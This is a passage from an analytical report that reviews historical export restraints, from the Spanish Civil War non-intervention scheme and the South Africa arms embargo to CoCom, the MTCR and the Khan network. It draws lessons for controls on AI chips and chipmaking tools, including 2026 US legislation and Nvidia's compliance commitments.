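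Poland had also promised not to intervene, but its methods were closer to those of a modern diverter. Its officials passed off sales to the Spanish Republic as ordinary commercial deals, which international brokers arranged for supposed customers in Latin America and elsewhere. Historians have identified 54 shipments from the ports of Danzig and Gdynia between September 1936 and February 1939. The sales came to about $40 million, or 5–7% of the Republic's military spending. Most of the weapons were old or worn out, and the Republic overpaid for them by 20–30%.

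That overcharge gives a rough idea of the risk. If a broker earns a 25% premium and loses only the goods when caught, the diversion condition puts the threshold at 25/125. Patrols would therefore have had to confiscate one cargo in five to make the trade unprofitable, but they had no power to confiscate cargo.

Little of the German and Italian aid to the rebels in Spain was hidden. Reporters saw German aircraft and Italian troops, and the Republic complained about them publicly. The Committee mainly lacked the will to act on this information, because Britain and France cared more about keeping Germany and Italy in the talks than about proving what they had sent.

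#### Who paid for the leaks

Under the agreement, Britain refused to sell arms and France mostly refused too, although it sometimes let arms across its border. This hurt the Republic more than the rebels, because a recognised government could otherwise have bought weapons openly in both countries. Franco kept receiving supplies from two governments that had signed. When some suppliers keep a restraint and others ignore it, the side supplied by the violators gains an advantage that an average rate of leakage would not show.

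Britain and France mainly wanted to keep the war from spreading beyond Spain, and it did not spread. It's unclear how much the agreement contributed to this, since none of the large powers wanted a general war in 1937.

That September, nine states met at Nyon in Switzerland to stop submarines from sinking merchant ships in the Mediterranean. Everyone knew the submarines were Italian, but the states met without Italy and avoided naming it by calling the attacks piracy. They authorised their warships to hit back at any submarine that attacked a neutral ship, and the sinkings soon declined. This was easier than stopping arms deliveries, because attacks on ships are visible and warships were nearby. But the states had also excluded Italy and agreed in advance what they would do, and the Committee in London had done neither.

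### The United Nations embargo on South Africa

On 7 August 1963 the UN Security Council passed Resolution 181, which called on all states to stop selling and shipping arms to South Africa because of apartheid. Nine members voted for it, and Britain and France abstained. The resolution was not binding, and the Council set up no body to check compliance. The United States had already announced that it would stop its sales by the end of that year. France kept selling and became South Africa's main supplier of fighters, helicopters and submarines.

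South Africa had little reason to smuggle arms while France was willing to sell them. It also faced no serious external threat and was not equipped to fight far from home. The small number of smuggling cases that came to light in these years is therefore very weak evidence of whether the voluntary embargo worked. A low number of cases would be equally weak evidence about any chip restraint that one large supplier ignores.

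#### Licensed production

South Africa also bought the right to make weapons itself. It began building the Eland, a version of a French Panhard armoured car, in the early 1960s, and a few years later the Impala, a jet trainer and light attack aircraft based on the Italian Aermacchi MB-326.

Licensed production usually moves in stages. The foreign company first supplies complete machines, then kits for local workers to assemble, and finally only the parts that the local factory can't make. Along the way it hands over drawings, tools and training. An embargo imposed late in this process leaves the local factory with the knowledge it has already gained and stops only the last few imported parts, though these may still matter a great deal if one of them is the engine.

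The Security Council was slow to restrict manufacturing under licence. Resolution 181 covered finished arms, and a second appeal in December 1963 added equipment and materials for making them. The Council did not ask governments to revoke manufacturing licences until Resolution 282 in 1970. All three measures were voluntary. Resolution 418, which made the embargo mandatory on 4 November 1977, banned new licences but told governments only to review existing ones with a view to ending them. By then, the Eland and the Impala were both established products of South African factories.

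#### The Space Research shipments

In 1975 South Africa sent troops into Angola, where they met Cuban forces with Soviet rocket launchers that outranged South African guns. South Africa urgently wanted better artillery and France was not offering any, so it turned to the Space Research Corporation, whose site straddled the border between Vermont and Canada. The company's founder, Gerald Bull, had designed a 155-millimetre shell with an unusually long range.

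According to an internal CIA note, American prosecutors believed that between 1976 and 1978 the company exported about 50,000 shells, eight gun barrels, two radar vans and technical data from the United States to Canada, then sent them through Antigua or Spain to South Africa. The exports to Canada looked ordinary on paper, and the destinations declared after that were not under embargo.

Journalists made the affair public. In November 1978 the BBC programme *Panorama* alleged that at least 40,000 shells had passed through Antigua, a Caribbean island whose defence and foreign affairs Britain then controlled. *Arms funnelled to S.A. via island* (NZPA-Reuter) reports that the programme also claimed Britain's representative had told the island's leader that Britain would resist an independent inquiry. Hansard (1978) records that when David Steel, the Liberal leader, asked about the affair in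 Parliament, a Foreign Office minister replied that investigations were continuing and that Antigua had told the company to wind down its work there.

The punishment was light. Bull and another executive pleaded guilty in March 1980 to breaking American export rules, and each served between four and five months in prison. The court fined the company $45,000, less than a dollar for each shell, and it went bankrupt without paying. Officials may have been cautious partly because, according to the CIA note, some of the accused had had "substantial contact" with the agency, which a trial would probably have made public. Congress returned to the case in March 1982, when the House Subcommittee on Africa held the hearing *Enforcement of the United States arms embargo against South Africa* (1982). The subcommittee's staff had put the total at about 60,000 shells and at least four complete guns, but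 four years after the last shipment, officials still disagreed about the number of shells by at least 10,000.

#### What legal force changed in 1977

France changed its behaviour most clearly. When the Security Council voted, French yards were building two corvettes and two submarines for South Africa, and one of the corvettes already had a South African name, *Good Hope*. France delivered none of them, and sold the corvettes to Argentina and the submarines to Pakistan. Warships are large, slow to build and impossible to disguise, so France, a permanent member of the Council, could not have delivered them without openly defying a resolution it had just voted for.

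The 1977 resolution had much less effect on hidden trade. Space Research had started its shipments the year before, and they were already illegal because US law required American companies to have an export licence, regardless of the UN's appeal. Prosecutors charged Bull under that law. The resolution therefore added little in a country that already had a binding rule and the means to enforce it, and mattered more in countries that had sold openly because no rule stopped them.

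The embargo had been voluntary and unverified, and after it became compulsory it was still mostly unverified. In December 1977 the Council created a committee to oversee it, but the committee had no inspectors and depended on what governments told it. Some of the embargo's terms were so vague that the Council had to clarify them nine years later, in Resolution 591.

Other events also confound the before-and-after comparison. The war in Angola changed what South Africa needed, and the police killings in Soweto in 1976 made selling arms to it much more embarrassing. France had begun to narrow its sales before the vote. Some of the apparent effect of the resolution's legal force probably came from the outrage that led to the resolution.

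#### Higher costs and later weapons

Many historians think the embargo hurt South Africa even though the country partly evaded it. South Africa had to pay brokers, build factories for small production runs and spend years developing equipment that other countries could order. Armscor, the state arms company, eventually used Space Research's technology to develop the G5 howitzer, which entered service in the early 1980s. Combat aircraft were harder to obtain, and South Africa could not buy a new type of fighter after 1977. It had to rebuild its old French Mirages with foreign help, and by 1987 its pilots over Angola were facing newer Soviet-made MiG-23s.

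The opposing view is that the embargo on South Africa created a competitor. *South Africa's War Machine* (Nairn 1986) reports that by about 1983 Armscor was demonstrating weapons to a visitor from a Central American army and discussing a line of credit. In 1984 the Security Council asked states not to buy South African arms. Samsung and other Korean manufacturers gained similarly from the 1986 deal on memory chips.

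Both views fit the record, because the embargo affected some weapons more than others. A country with a steel industry can make shells and gun barrels once it has the drawings and some samples. It can't make a modern jet engine that way or easily smuggle in a squadron of fighters. A leading AI chip is about as hard to make as a jet engine, but chips are easier to smuggle than fighters because thousands fit in a shipping container. The South African case therefore gives some reason to expect that a chip restraint would delay home production for years, but much less reason to expect it to keep out finished chips.

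The embargo lasted until 1994, when the Security Council lifted it after South Africa's first democratic election.

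## Historical records of supplier groups for sensitive technology

When the United States stopped selling arms to South Africa, France kept selling them. A supplier group tries to stop a buyer refused by one member from going to another.

The members of a supplier group agree on a list of sensitive goods. Each government then writes the list into its own law and decides for itself which sales to license. Companies are therefore legally bound by the controls, but governments have only promised each other to apply them. The four main groups have no inspectors of their own.

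| Group | Founded | Goods | Members | How members limit each other's sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom | 1949, closed 1994 | Arms, nuclear goods and civilian technology with military uses | 17 at the end | Any member could block an exception to the embargo |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975 | Nuclear goods and related civilian technology | 48 | Members consult before selling what another has refused |
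| MTCR | 1987 | Missiles, drones and the means to make them | 35 | Since 1994, members refuse what another has refused |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | Conventional arms and civilian technology with military uses | 42 | Members exchange information and each decides alone |

Governments and companies may cheat, but a supplier group's members may also disagree about what they promised, in which case nobody has clearly cheated.

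### CoCom and the milling machines

CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, restricted Western sales to the Soviet Union and other communist countries. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) describes it as a "gentlemen's agreement" with no treaty and no sanctions for members that ignored it. It had about a dozen permanent staff in Paris and a budget of roughly $500,000 a year. A member needed the consent of all the others to sell a listed item, but each member decided for itself whether to tell the others about a sale.

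Governments sometimes used that freedom. In 1976 the American company Cyril Bath applied to sell the Soviet Union ten presses for shaping metal. The US government first refused, then changed its mind because similar presses were available from France. CoCom turned the application down because France had never admitted supplying such machines. According to Wrubel, French firms had exported them without CoCom's approval, and Cyril Bath, which had asked for permission, lost the sale.

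CoCom had safeguards against diversion. An importing government could certify that goods had arrived and that nobody would re-export them without its permission. This helped when a smuggler planned to send goods through a friendly country, but not when the exporter shipped them straight to the Soviet Union under a false description.

#### A nine-axis machine with a two-axis licence

In the mid-1970s, Toshiba Machine, a Japanese manufacturer just over half owned by Toshiba Corporation, refused a Soviet order for advanced milling machines, then saw a French rival apparently take the business. Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise* recounts this from an inquiry by lawyers Toshiba Corporation hired. When Soviet officials asked again in 1979 and 1980, Toshiba Machine's president told his export manager to "do what had to be done to get the business." As in the supplier game, a company that believed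 others were selling saw little point in abstaining.

The Soviet trade organisation Tekmashimport made its approach through Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading company with an office in Moscow. C. Itoh, one of Japan's largest trading houses, handled the export, and Kongsberg, a state-owned Norwegian arms firm, supplied the computers to control the machines. The parties signed five contracts in 1981, two of them to pay Wako Koeki for arranging the deal.

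CoCom banned the sale of milling machines whose computers controlled more than two axes of movement. Toshiba Machine's MBP-110 had nine, which let it cut the complex curves of a large propeller. For the export, the company fitted a two-axis controller and changed the model name to TDP 70/110. MITI, the Japanese trade ministry, then certified that the machine needed no special approval. Kongsberg, which supplied the computers, told the Norwegian authorities that they were for the simpler model. Once the machines reached Leningrad, Kongsberg's staff converted them back.

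The export applications in the Toshiba-Kongsberg case named a civilian site in Leningrad, but the machines went to the Baltic shipyard. Each was two storeys high and weighed over 220 tonnes, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014). Even machines this large went undetected because no official compared them with the paperwork. According to Wrubel, Japan's MITI had 34 export inspectors and Norway had six licensing staff, while the American licensing office had 488. The US National Academies describe a Japanese system that relied on companies to fill in their applications truthfully.

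In 1984 Toshiba Machine shipped four smaller, five-axis machines labeled as "drilling machines", this time without Kongsberg. The Christian Science Monitor's *US ire grows as details of Toshiba Machine affair unfold* reports that the lawyers' inquiry found Wako Koeki knew about the deception in both sales but C. Itoh apparently did not. C. Itoh's involvement may still have made the fraud easier, because MITI officials tended to trust applications that came through a large trading house.

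The price would not have revealed the sale either. Wrubel gives the catalogue price of an MBP-110 as $4–5 million, and the Soviet Union paid $17.4 million for four, or about $4.35 million each. Toshiba Machine apparently took the risk for an ordinary price because it was short of orders. Checking for black-market premiums helps to reveal diversion by resellers, but it may not reveal sales by a manufacturer that wants the business.

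#### The whistleblower and the penalties

Kazuo Kumagai, who managed Wako Koeki's Moscow office, reported the sale to CoCom. Japanese officials claimed that he had first asked for money to keep quiet. Pentagon officials said instead that they had pieced the story together from a series of clues. MITI questioned Toshiba Machine in early 1986, but the company's staff lied and burned documents in the factory furnaces, and MITI closed the case.

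It reopened the case only after an American newspaper published the story in March 1987. Police raided 14 offices and homes on 30 April and took away two roomfuls of evidence, according to the chronology in the Office of Management and Budget's *Department of State Position Papers on Mandatory Trade Sanctions* (1987). An insider had made a correct accusation more than a year earlier, but the authorities had failed to confirm it when they asked the accused.

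By then, the three-year time limit for prosecuting anyone in Japan for selling the machines had passed. Prosecutors could bring charges only over a later shipment of 12 cutter heads and some software. The Tokyo District Court fined the company 2 million yen and gave two managers suspended prison sentences (*The State of Japan v. Toshiba Machine Co., and others*, 1988). In Norway the limit was two years, and prosecutors had charged one of the eight people under investigation when it expired.

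The diversion condition assumed that a reseller who is caught loses the sale, but Toshiba Machine had already delivered the goods and collected the money. Such a sale is profitable on average whenever the chance of getting caught, q, is below g/L, the gain divided by the later loss. The two sales brought in about $28.1 million and the fine was about $15,700, so at a profit margin of 1% the company would have come out ahead even if it had been certain of getting caught.

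Other penalties cost Toshiba Machine more. Japan barred the company from trading with 14 Soviet-bloc countries for a year, which King's College London values at over $100 million in lost exports. If the company earned the same margin on those exports as on the milling machines, the margin cancels out and the threshold is 28.1/100, or about 28%. Including the American penalties would lower the threshold further. According to National Archives records, an executive order barred Toshiba Machine, Kongsberg Trading and both parent companies from US government contracts for three years. The United States also banned imports from the two subsidiaries until 28 December 1991, according to the U.S. Customs Service's *Removal of Toshiba Sanction Regulations* (1996).

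The State Department had opposed making such sanctions compulsory, arguing that they would weaken allied cooperation and that detailed standards would show exporters how to stay just outside them. Congress nevertheless passed a law that penalized violations of commitments CoCom itself could not enforce. Under the U.S. Code's *Multilateral export control violations*, the President must, with some exceptions, impose two to five years of sanctions on a foreign company that breaks its own country's CoCom rules and in doing so substantially strengthens Soviet forces in certain fields.

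The Toshiba-Kongsberg case was mainly cheating by companies, and the CoCom members' promise was clear. The Japanese press reported a memo in which a MITI official supposedly advised Toshiba on getting around CoCom's rules, but the court found that the company had exploited MITI's trust. The Norwegian government's role is harder to judge because the state owned Kongsberg, and King's College London reports that investigators were reluctant to look further for that reason.

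#### Damage and delay

A Pentagon official estimated that the Soviet Union had gained seven to ten years in propeller development and that the United States would need $25–30 billion to respond. Other estimates run from $1 billion to $100 billion, a range too wide to be useful. American officials contradicted each other about whether Soviet propellers became quieter before or after the sale, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*. The court found no proof of harm to international security. Toshiba Machine's employees had seen a French machine cutting a "very twisted propeller" at the Baltic shipyard, so the Soviet navy may not have depended on the Japanese machines.

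CoCom still made buying harder. The Soviet Union needed false licences, a willing manufacturer and repeated visits by foreign engineers to get machines that a Western shipyard could have ordered from a catalogue. In 1982 the CIA estimated that about 70% of the militarily useful Western technology the Soviet Union acquired came through its intelligence services. This suggests that the embargo made lawful purchase difficult but let much through. How far it held back Soviet technology is disputed, since central planning would have slowed innovation anyway.

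CoCom closed in March 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, covers chips and chipmaking equipment as well as arms, but no member can veto another's exports. Russia is a member, but China is not. Changes to its control list need every member's agreement, so Russia can block new entries, and some members have coordinated controls on chipmaking tools outside the group.

### The Missile Technology Control Regime and Condor II

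The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) began in April 1987 as an understanding among the G7 countries. Its members promise the most restraint in exporting "Category I" goods, which are missiles and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, their main subsystems, and the factories that make them. Members have more freedom to export Category II goods, which include many parts and materials with civilian uses.

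Ozga (1994), in *A Chronology of the Missile Technology Control Regime*, traces American concern about missile proliferation to events such as Iraq's attempt to buy retired rocket stages from Italy in 1979 and a German company's rocket test in Libya in 1981. Foreign firms could evidently supply a missile programme even if their governments had not decided to sell a missile.

One large example was the Condor II missile, which Argentina's air force developed with Egypt and Iraq after Argentina lost the Falklands war of 1982. The Consen group, a consortium of technical firms based in Zug, Switzerland, directed the project, and the German company Messerschmitt-Bölkow-Blohm provided most of the expertise, according to NTI, an American nuclear security organisation. Argentina also passed missile goods on to Egypt and Iraq.

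The Condor II missile shows how awkward a two-part threshold can be. The Los Angeles Times (1993) gave it a range of about 600 miles with up to 1,000 pounds (454 kilograms). The Federation of American Scientists' *Badr-2000*, named after the Iraqi version, gives a range of around 1,000 kilometres with 350 kilograms. Both payloads are below 500 kilograms, but a missile that can carry 350 kilograms that far could carry 500 well beyond 300 kilometres, so Condor II belonged in Category I.

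It is hard to show that any government broke an MTCR commitment over Condor II. Argentina, Egypt and Iraq had made none, and Switzerland did not join until 1992. West Germany was a founding member, but the joint project had started by 1985, before the MTCR existed, so German engineers' early work on it broke no commitment. Later German help may have defeated the purpose of West Germany's commitment without breaking German law, which then placed few limits on work Germans did for companies abroad.

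American law did cover some of the supplies. In June 1988, US agents arrested Abdelkader Helmy, an Egyptian-born rocket engineer in California, for trying to send missile materials to Egypt. He later pleaded guilty, and Egypt left the project in 1989.

President Carlos Menem of Argentina cancelled the contract with Consen in August 1990 and had officially ended the Condor II programme by November, according to a CIA report that FAS describes. The missile never flew, but the air force resisted the cancellation, and dismantling the programme took until 1993.

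Supporters of the MTCR count this as one of its main successes, and it probably contributed. NTI says the regime and the collapse of the funding arrangement both impeded the flow of expertise and money. But Argentina also had a severe economic crisis, a new president, Carlos Menem, who wanted control of the air force, and an American offer of computer and nuclear technology. Delay mattered because it gave these other pressures time to work. If the missile had been ready in 1988, Menem would have had to give up a finished weapon.

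The MTCR could also reward restraint with membership. Argentina joined in 1993, and Poland and the Czech Republic destroyed ballistic missiles partly to improve their chances of joining. Brazil and South Africa shelved or gave up missile and space-launch programmes. The group had much less influence over North Korea, a non-member that sold missiles, or over missiles already delivered. Iraq never obtained the Condor II missile, but it extended the range of its Soviet-made Scuds and fired them at Israel and Saudi Arabia in 1991.

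### China's promises and the M-11

China's dispute with the United States over missiles began when the two governments interpreted a Chinese promise differently. China was not a member of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), and its sale of long-range missiles to Saudi Arabia in 1988 broke no promise because it had not yet made one. In 1991 American officials accused Chinese firms of supplying Pakistan with technology for the M-11, a short-range ballistic missile. Over the next decade Beijing gave several assurances, and the United States lifted or waived sanctions in return.

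| Date | Chinese assurance | American response |
|---|---|---|
| November 1991 to February 1992 | To observe the MTCR's guidelines and parameters, first verbally and then in a letter | Lifted the sanctions of June 1991 |
| October 1994 | Not to export ground-to-ground missiles inherently capable of carrying 500 kg for 300 km | Lifted sanctions that it had imposed in August 1993 |
| November 2000 | Not to help any country develop missiles of that class that could deliver nuclear weapons | Waived sanctions for past help to Pakistan and Iran |

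China put the M-11's range at a little under 300 kilometres, so it treated the missile as outside the MTCR limit. But that range was for a warhead of about 800 kilograms. With a lighter warhead, the missile reaches a higher speed before its fuel runs out and flies further. American officials argued that the M-11 could fly more than 300 kilometres with a 500-kilogram warhead, and that the MTCR had always taken this trade-off between range and payload into account. The 1994 statement settled the point in their favour by using the phrase "inherently capable".

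The same problem arises with a chip that a manufacturer has slowed down to meet a limit. A rule based on performance as sold permits the chip, while a rule based on inherent capability also counts what the hardware could do if the buyer removed the restriction. Toshiba Machine's nine-axis machine with a two-axis controller would not have been allowed under the second rule.

Beijing also considered its first promise conditional. It objected strongly when the United States agreed to sell F-16 fighters to Taiwan in September 1992. After the sanctions of August 1993, a Chinese vice foreign minister said his government might have to reconsider its commitment to the MTCR. The two sides never fully agreed on whether the promise covered components. China had accepted the "guidelines and parameters" but not the MTCR's annex, the long list of parts and production equipment.

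American intelligence agencies reportedly concluded that Pakistan had received more than 30 complete M-11s, probably from late 1992, and kept them in crates at the Sargodha air base. China and Pakistan denied it. If the reports were right, the deliveries broke the 1992 promise as Washington interpreted it, but not as Beijing did. They would have clearly breached the 1994 statement had they come after it.

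The missile plant is harder to classify. In August 1996 American newspapers reported that intelligence analysts believed China was helping Pakistan build a factory near Rawalpindi for missiles like the M-11. Production facilities are among the MTCR's most tightly restricted goods, but the 1994 statement mentioned only missiles. Helping with the plant would have defeated the statement's purpose without violating its wording, much as licensed production in South Africa avoided an embargo on finished arms.

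China's promise of November 2000 was much clearer because it covered help with missile development. In September 2001 the United States imposed sanctions on a Chinese company for supplying Pakistan's missile programme, a charge Beijing denied. The two governments also disagreed about whether China could still fulfil contracts its firms had signed before the promise, because they had not agreed on a rule for such contracts.

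State-owned firms carried out much of the suspected trade, so the distinction between government and company is weaker in China's case than in Japan's. China did not publish a missile export-control list until August 2002. Before that, an exporter could undermine the government's promise to other countries without breaking any published Chinese rule. Even if senior officials hadn't approved a sale, they had failed to turn their promise into law. China applied to join the MTCR in 2004, but members did not admit it because they doubted its export controls.

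The assurances had some value. China reportedly dropped a planned sale to Syria of M-9 missiles, which have a longer range than the M-11, and nobody has shown that it exported complete Category I missiles in the years just after 1994. Its later promises were also more precise than its first. But China obtained sanctions relief three times in return for similar promises, which gave it some reason to keep the early ones vague.

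The United States has also reinterpreted the MTCR to suit its own exports. In 2020 it announced that it would apply the rules more leniently to drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres an hour, to sell them more quickly. An AI chip restraint would have the same weakness if each supplier could interpret the limit for itself.

### The Khan network and the Nuclear Suppliers Group

India tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its guidelines are voluntary, but members who follow them ask buyers of nuclear equipment to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), so the group relies on another body's inspectors. Inspections work best for a reactor at a declared site and much less well for a container of metal parts.

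Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the early 1970s for a contractor to Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium. He took centrifuge designs back to Pakistan. A centrifuge spins uranium gas at high speed to separate the kind of uranium needed for reactor fuel or bombs, and a plant needs thousands of them. Buyers working for Khan obtained many parts from European companies, sometimes legally because export lists had gaps. In 1978, for example, a British firm sold Pakistan inverters, which control a centrifuge's speed, before Britain restricted their export.

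From the late 1980s, Khan and his associates used their purchasing network to sell centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. They operated largely through Dubai. Libya, their most ambitious customer, ordered about 10,000 centrifuges.

#### Centrifuge parts from Malaysia

Buhary Syed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, arranged for Scomi Precision Engineering in Malaysia to make some of the parts. According to a Malaysian police report published in February 2004, the factory made 14 kinds of component and sent them to Dubai in four consignments between December 2002 and August 2003. A Swiss engineer, Urs Tinner, supervised the technical work. The company said it believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry.

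Malaysia did not belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group and had no general law controlling such exports. If the company's account was true, neither the company nor the Malaysian government had broken a promise. The network had found a manufacturer outside the restraint that could make precise metal parts from drawings.

In October 2003 American and British intelligence traced a shipment to the *BBC China*, a German-owned cargo ship bound for Libya. At the authorities' request, its owner diverted it to Taranto in Italy, where officials removed five containers of centrifuge parts. They missed another, which reached Libya in March 2004. The Libyan government then reported it to the IAEA.

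Libya started secret talks with Britain and the United States in March 2003, before the seizure, and badly wanted an end to economic sanctions. It gave up its nuclear weapons programme that December. American officials often credit the seizure, which probably made it harder for Libya to keep bargaining while hiding the centrifuges. When it gave up the programme, Libya had run only small test groups of machines and, by its own account, had enriched no uranium. Many parts for the more advanced centrifuge had arrived, but not the rotors, which spin inside it and are among the hardest parts to make.

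Supplier controls partly explain this delay. Libya could not order an enrichment plant from a single company, so the network had to divide the work among factories in several countries. The programme stalled when one essential part was missing. But Libya also had few experienced engineers and might have struggled even with all the parts. An AI chip buyer would have fewer ways round a similar shortage of manufacturers, but would not need to manufacture anything if finished chips were already getting past the controls.

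#### A scientist or a state

Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004 and said he had acted without his government's authority. President Musharraf pardoned him the next day. Critics doubt he could have acted alone, since the army guarded his laboratory and military aircraft reportedly carried some of the goods to North Korea. Khan later withdrew his confession. Pakistan did not let foreign investigators question him directly, so outsiders cannot establish how much its leaders knew.

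Pakistan had never joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group or the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and its government had given only general assurances that it would not spread nuclear technology. Either senior officials approved the sales and those assurances were false, or the state had failed to control one of its own laboratories. Libya's violation was much clearer, because it had joined the binding treaty and broke it by hiding its work from inspectors.

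### Intelligence in place of inspection

Spies and informers supplied information that the supplier groups could not, but it was hard to use. American officials had evidence of China's M-11 missile deliveries for years without making a formal finding that complete missiles had arrived. They said the law required a high standard of proof. The administration also had a reason to set that standard high, because a finding would have triggered severe sanctions on trade with China. An inspector could have opened a crate to see what was inside, which a photograph could not show.

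Intelligence agencies may also prefer to watch a smuggler rather than stop him. Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, said in 2005 that the Netherlands had let Khan go in the 1970s because the CIA wanted to follow his activities. Khan's network then operated for many years before the *BBC China* seizure. The delay may have helped investigators find more of its members, but it gave Iran time to obtain centrifuge designs and parts.

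Secret sources also complicate punishment. Urs Tinner had worked with the CIA. In 2007 the Swiss government destroyed much of the evidence in the case against him, his brother and his father, citing the danger of spreading weapon designs. All three eventually received sentences that required no further prison time. Inspectors, by contrast, can produce a record that every party to a restraint has agreed in advance to accept.

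AI chips would be harder to monitor from outside than most of these goods. Satellite photos can show a data centre, but not who owns the chips inside or which customers use them. Insiders such as Kumagai might be more useful, because many people handle a large shipment and any of them can report it. But Kumagai's accusation produced no result until the police could search Toshiba Machine's offices. A supplier that has only promised restraint can't search a foreign reseller's premises unless the sales contract allows it.

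## What companies and governments have promised on AI hardware

In January 2023, officials from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands met in Washington and reportedly agreed to stop selling China some of the machines that print circuits onto silicon. They made the deal outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, where Russia could have blocked it, and have not published the terms. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), by Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, describes it as an informal agreement on tools "above certain technology performance thresholds."

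The 2023 deal between the three governments is voluntary and unverified. It has no published list like the one that members of the Missile Technology Control Regime can refer to in a dispute, so nobody outside the deal can tell whether a particular sale breaks it. Each government did write binding rules for its own companies, at its own pace.

### Older machines that China could still buy

Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, and the Dutch government has kept them out of China since 2019. ASML also ships 90% of the next best kind, immersion tools, which shine deep ultraviolet light through a layer of water. Fedasiuk and Torres report that the Netherlands did not extend its controls on these until September 2024, which gave Chinese chipmakers about two years to stock up. In October 2023 the United States set new limits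 on chipmaking equipment, apparently to match the Japanese and Dutch ones, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023).

Chinese buyers legally bought 70% of the immersion tools that ASML sold in 2024, or about 90 machines. An immersion tool can't print the finest features in one exposure, but a factory can expose the same layer two to four times. By 2022, SMIC, a Chinese foundry, was selling 7-nanometre chips made without extreme ultraviolet machines. The method is expensive. Fedasiuk and Torres cite estimates that SMIC's 5-nanometre process costs 40–50% more than TSMC's and that as few as 20% of the chips work.

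They also estimate that the 90 machines could produce several million wafers of 7-nanometre chips, which looks high for a year's work. Each machine can make about 2.4 million passes over a wafer in a year, or 216 million for all 90. A 7-nanometre chip needs more than 80 printing steps, and repeating the hardest dozen brings the total to roughly 92 to 116 passes. At that rate, the machines could produce about 2 million wafers a year if they did every step and never stopped.

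Even 2 million wafers would be plenty. Huawei's target for 2026 is 1.6 million AI chip dies (the separate pieces cut from a wafer). That is less than one good die per wafer, and a wafer holds dozens. Yet Fedasiuk and Torres put China's current output at only 1–2% of the American-led total, so printing machines are probably not the tightest limit on Chinese production. Low yields, memory and packaging may matter more, and many of the machines presumably make ordinary chips.

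Fedasiuk and Torres want governments to control tools by what they can produce, using measurable properties such as how precisely one layer lines up with the next. The "inherently capable" wording that settled the M-11 dispute used the same test. They also want to restrict servicing. The machines need specialist maintenance about every six months, which ASML often does in China, so a toolmaker still has some hold over a buyer after the sale.

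### The Match Act

The Match Act, a bill in the US Congress, would pressure the allies instead of relying on their consent. American officials would negotiate with them for a set period, after which the United States would apply its own controls to companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron, a Japanese toolmaker. It could claim authority over Dutch machines because they contain American parts, including light sources from the Californian company Cymer.

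On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the bill needed to go into the annual defence package, according to unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland. Congress still had to vote on the package, though it has passed one every year for half a century. An earlier version of the bill would have banned companies from maintaining restricted tools in China, but the drafters had softened this to allow the work with American permission.

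If the act passes, American law will bind toolmakers to the restraint whether or not their own governments agree, but their compliance won't be any better verified. ASML expects to earn about 20% of its 2026 revenue in China, and a Dutch government that had given in to pressure would have little reason to look hard for violations. Fedasiuk and Torres support the act, but they too expect friction with the Netherlands and think China will probably retaliate.

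### Nvidia's statement of 30 November 2026

Nvidia made its main public promises on 30 November 2026, the day before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to answer questions from Congress about chips that had reached China.

Nvidia promised no export limits of its own in the statement that Mint's *Nvidia announces expanded national security, export control compliance programs* quotes at length. The company said it had "confidence in Congress, working with the Administration, to establish appropriate limits" on which chips go to countries of concern and how many. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* nevertheless reported that the company's plans included limits on the types and quantities of chips it could export.

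Nvidia's new commitment was to require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States to run Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers confirm the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. The November 2026 rule does not seem to require such software. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule requires suppliers to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers and to warn buyers that a later change of use may need a licence.

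Nvidia had previously resisted chip tracking. It belonged to an industry group that called tracking untested and possibly infeasible, and it answered one proposal from lawmakers with "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products," according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*. By the time Nvidia changed its mind, Congress was close to making tracking compulsory. The Chip Security Act, part of the same defence package as the Match Act, would direct the Commerce Department to require a location or inventory check on advanced chips sent abroad. Japan had likewise announced its limit on car exports while Congress was considering a quota.

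The software covered more than 100,000 chips at the time of the announcement, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. But Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*, citing TechCrunch, reports that the software sends no data directly to Nvidia and cannot identify smuggled chips by itself. A buyer who intends to divert chips is unlikely to install it on them. The missing chips would be noticed only if someone compared the chips reporting through the software with those the buyer received.

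Nvidia also said it would "continue" to check customer sites after delivery, so those checks were not new. It has not disclosed how it will enforce them or what happens to a customer who fails one, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

Nvidia also promised to implement the new remote access rules worldwide, which the law already requires, though that might change. WilmerHale points out that BIS had pressed Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers to regulate rented computing. Nvidia now supports such a law. If a court struck the rules down before Congress acted, following them would become voluntary, and Nvidia would have to decide whether to keep its promise.

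Nvidia signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026, a voluntary agreement between President Trump and six technology companies. Press reports described commitments to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, none of which limits exports. In November, Nvidia's board set up a committee on national security and export controls. Nvidia said the committee will retain independent experts, but the company will choose and pay them.

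### Sales that Nvidia stopped or limited

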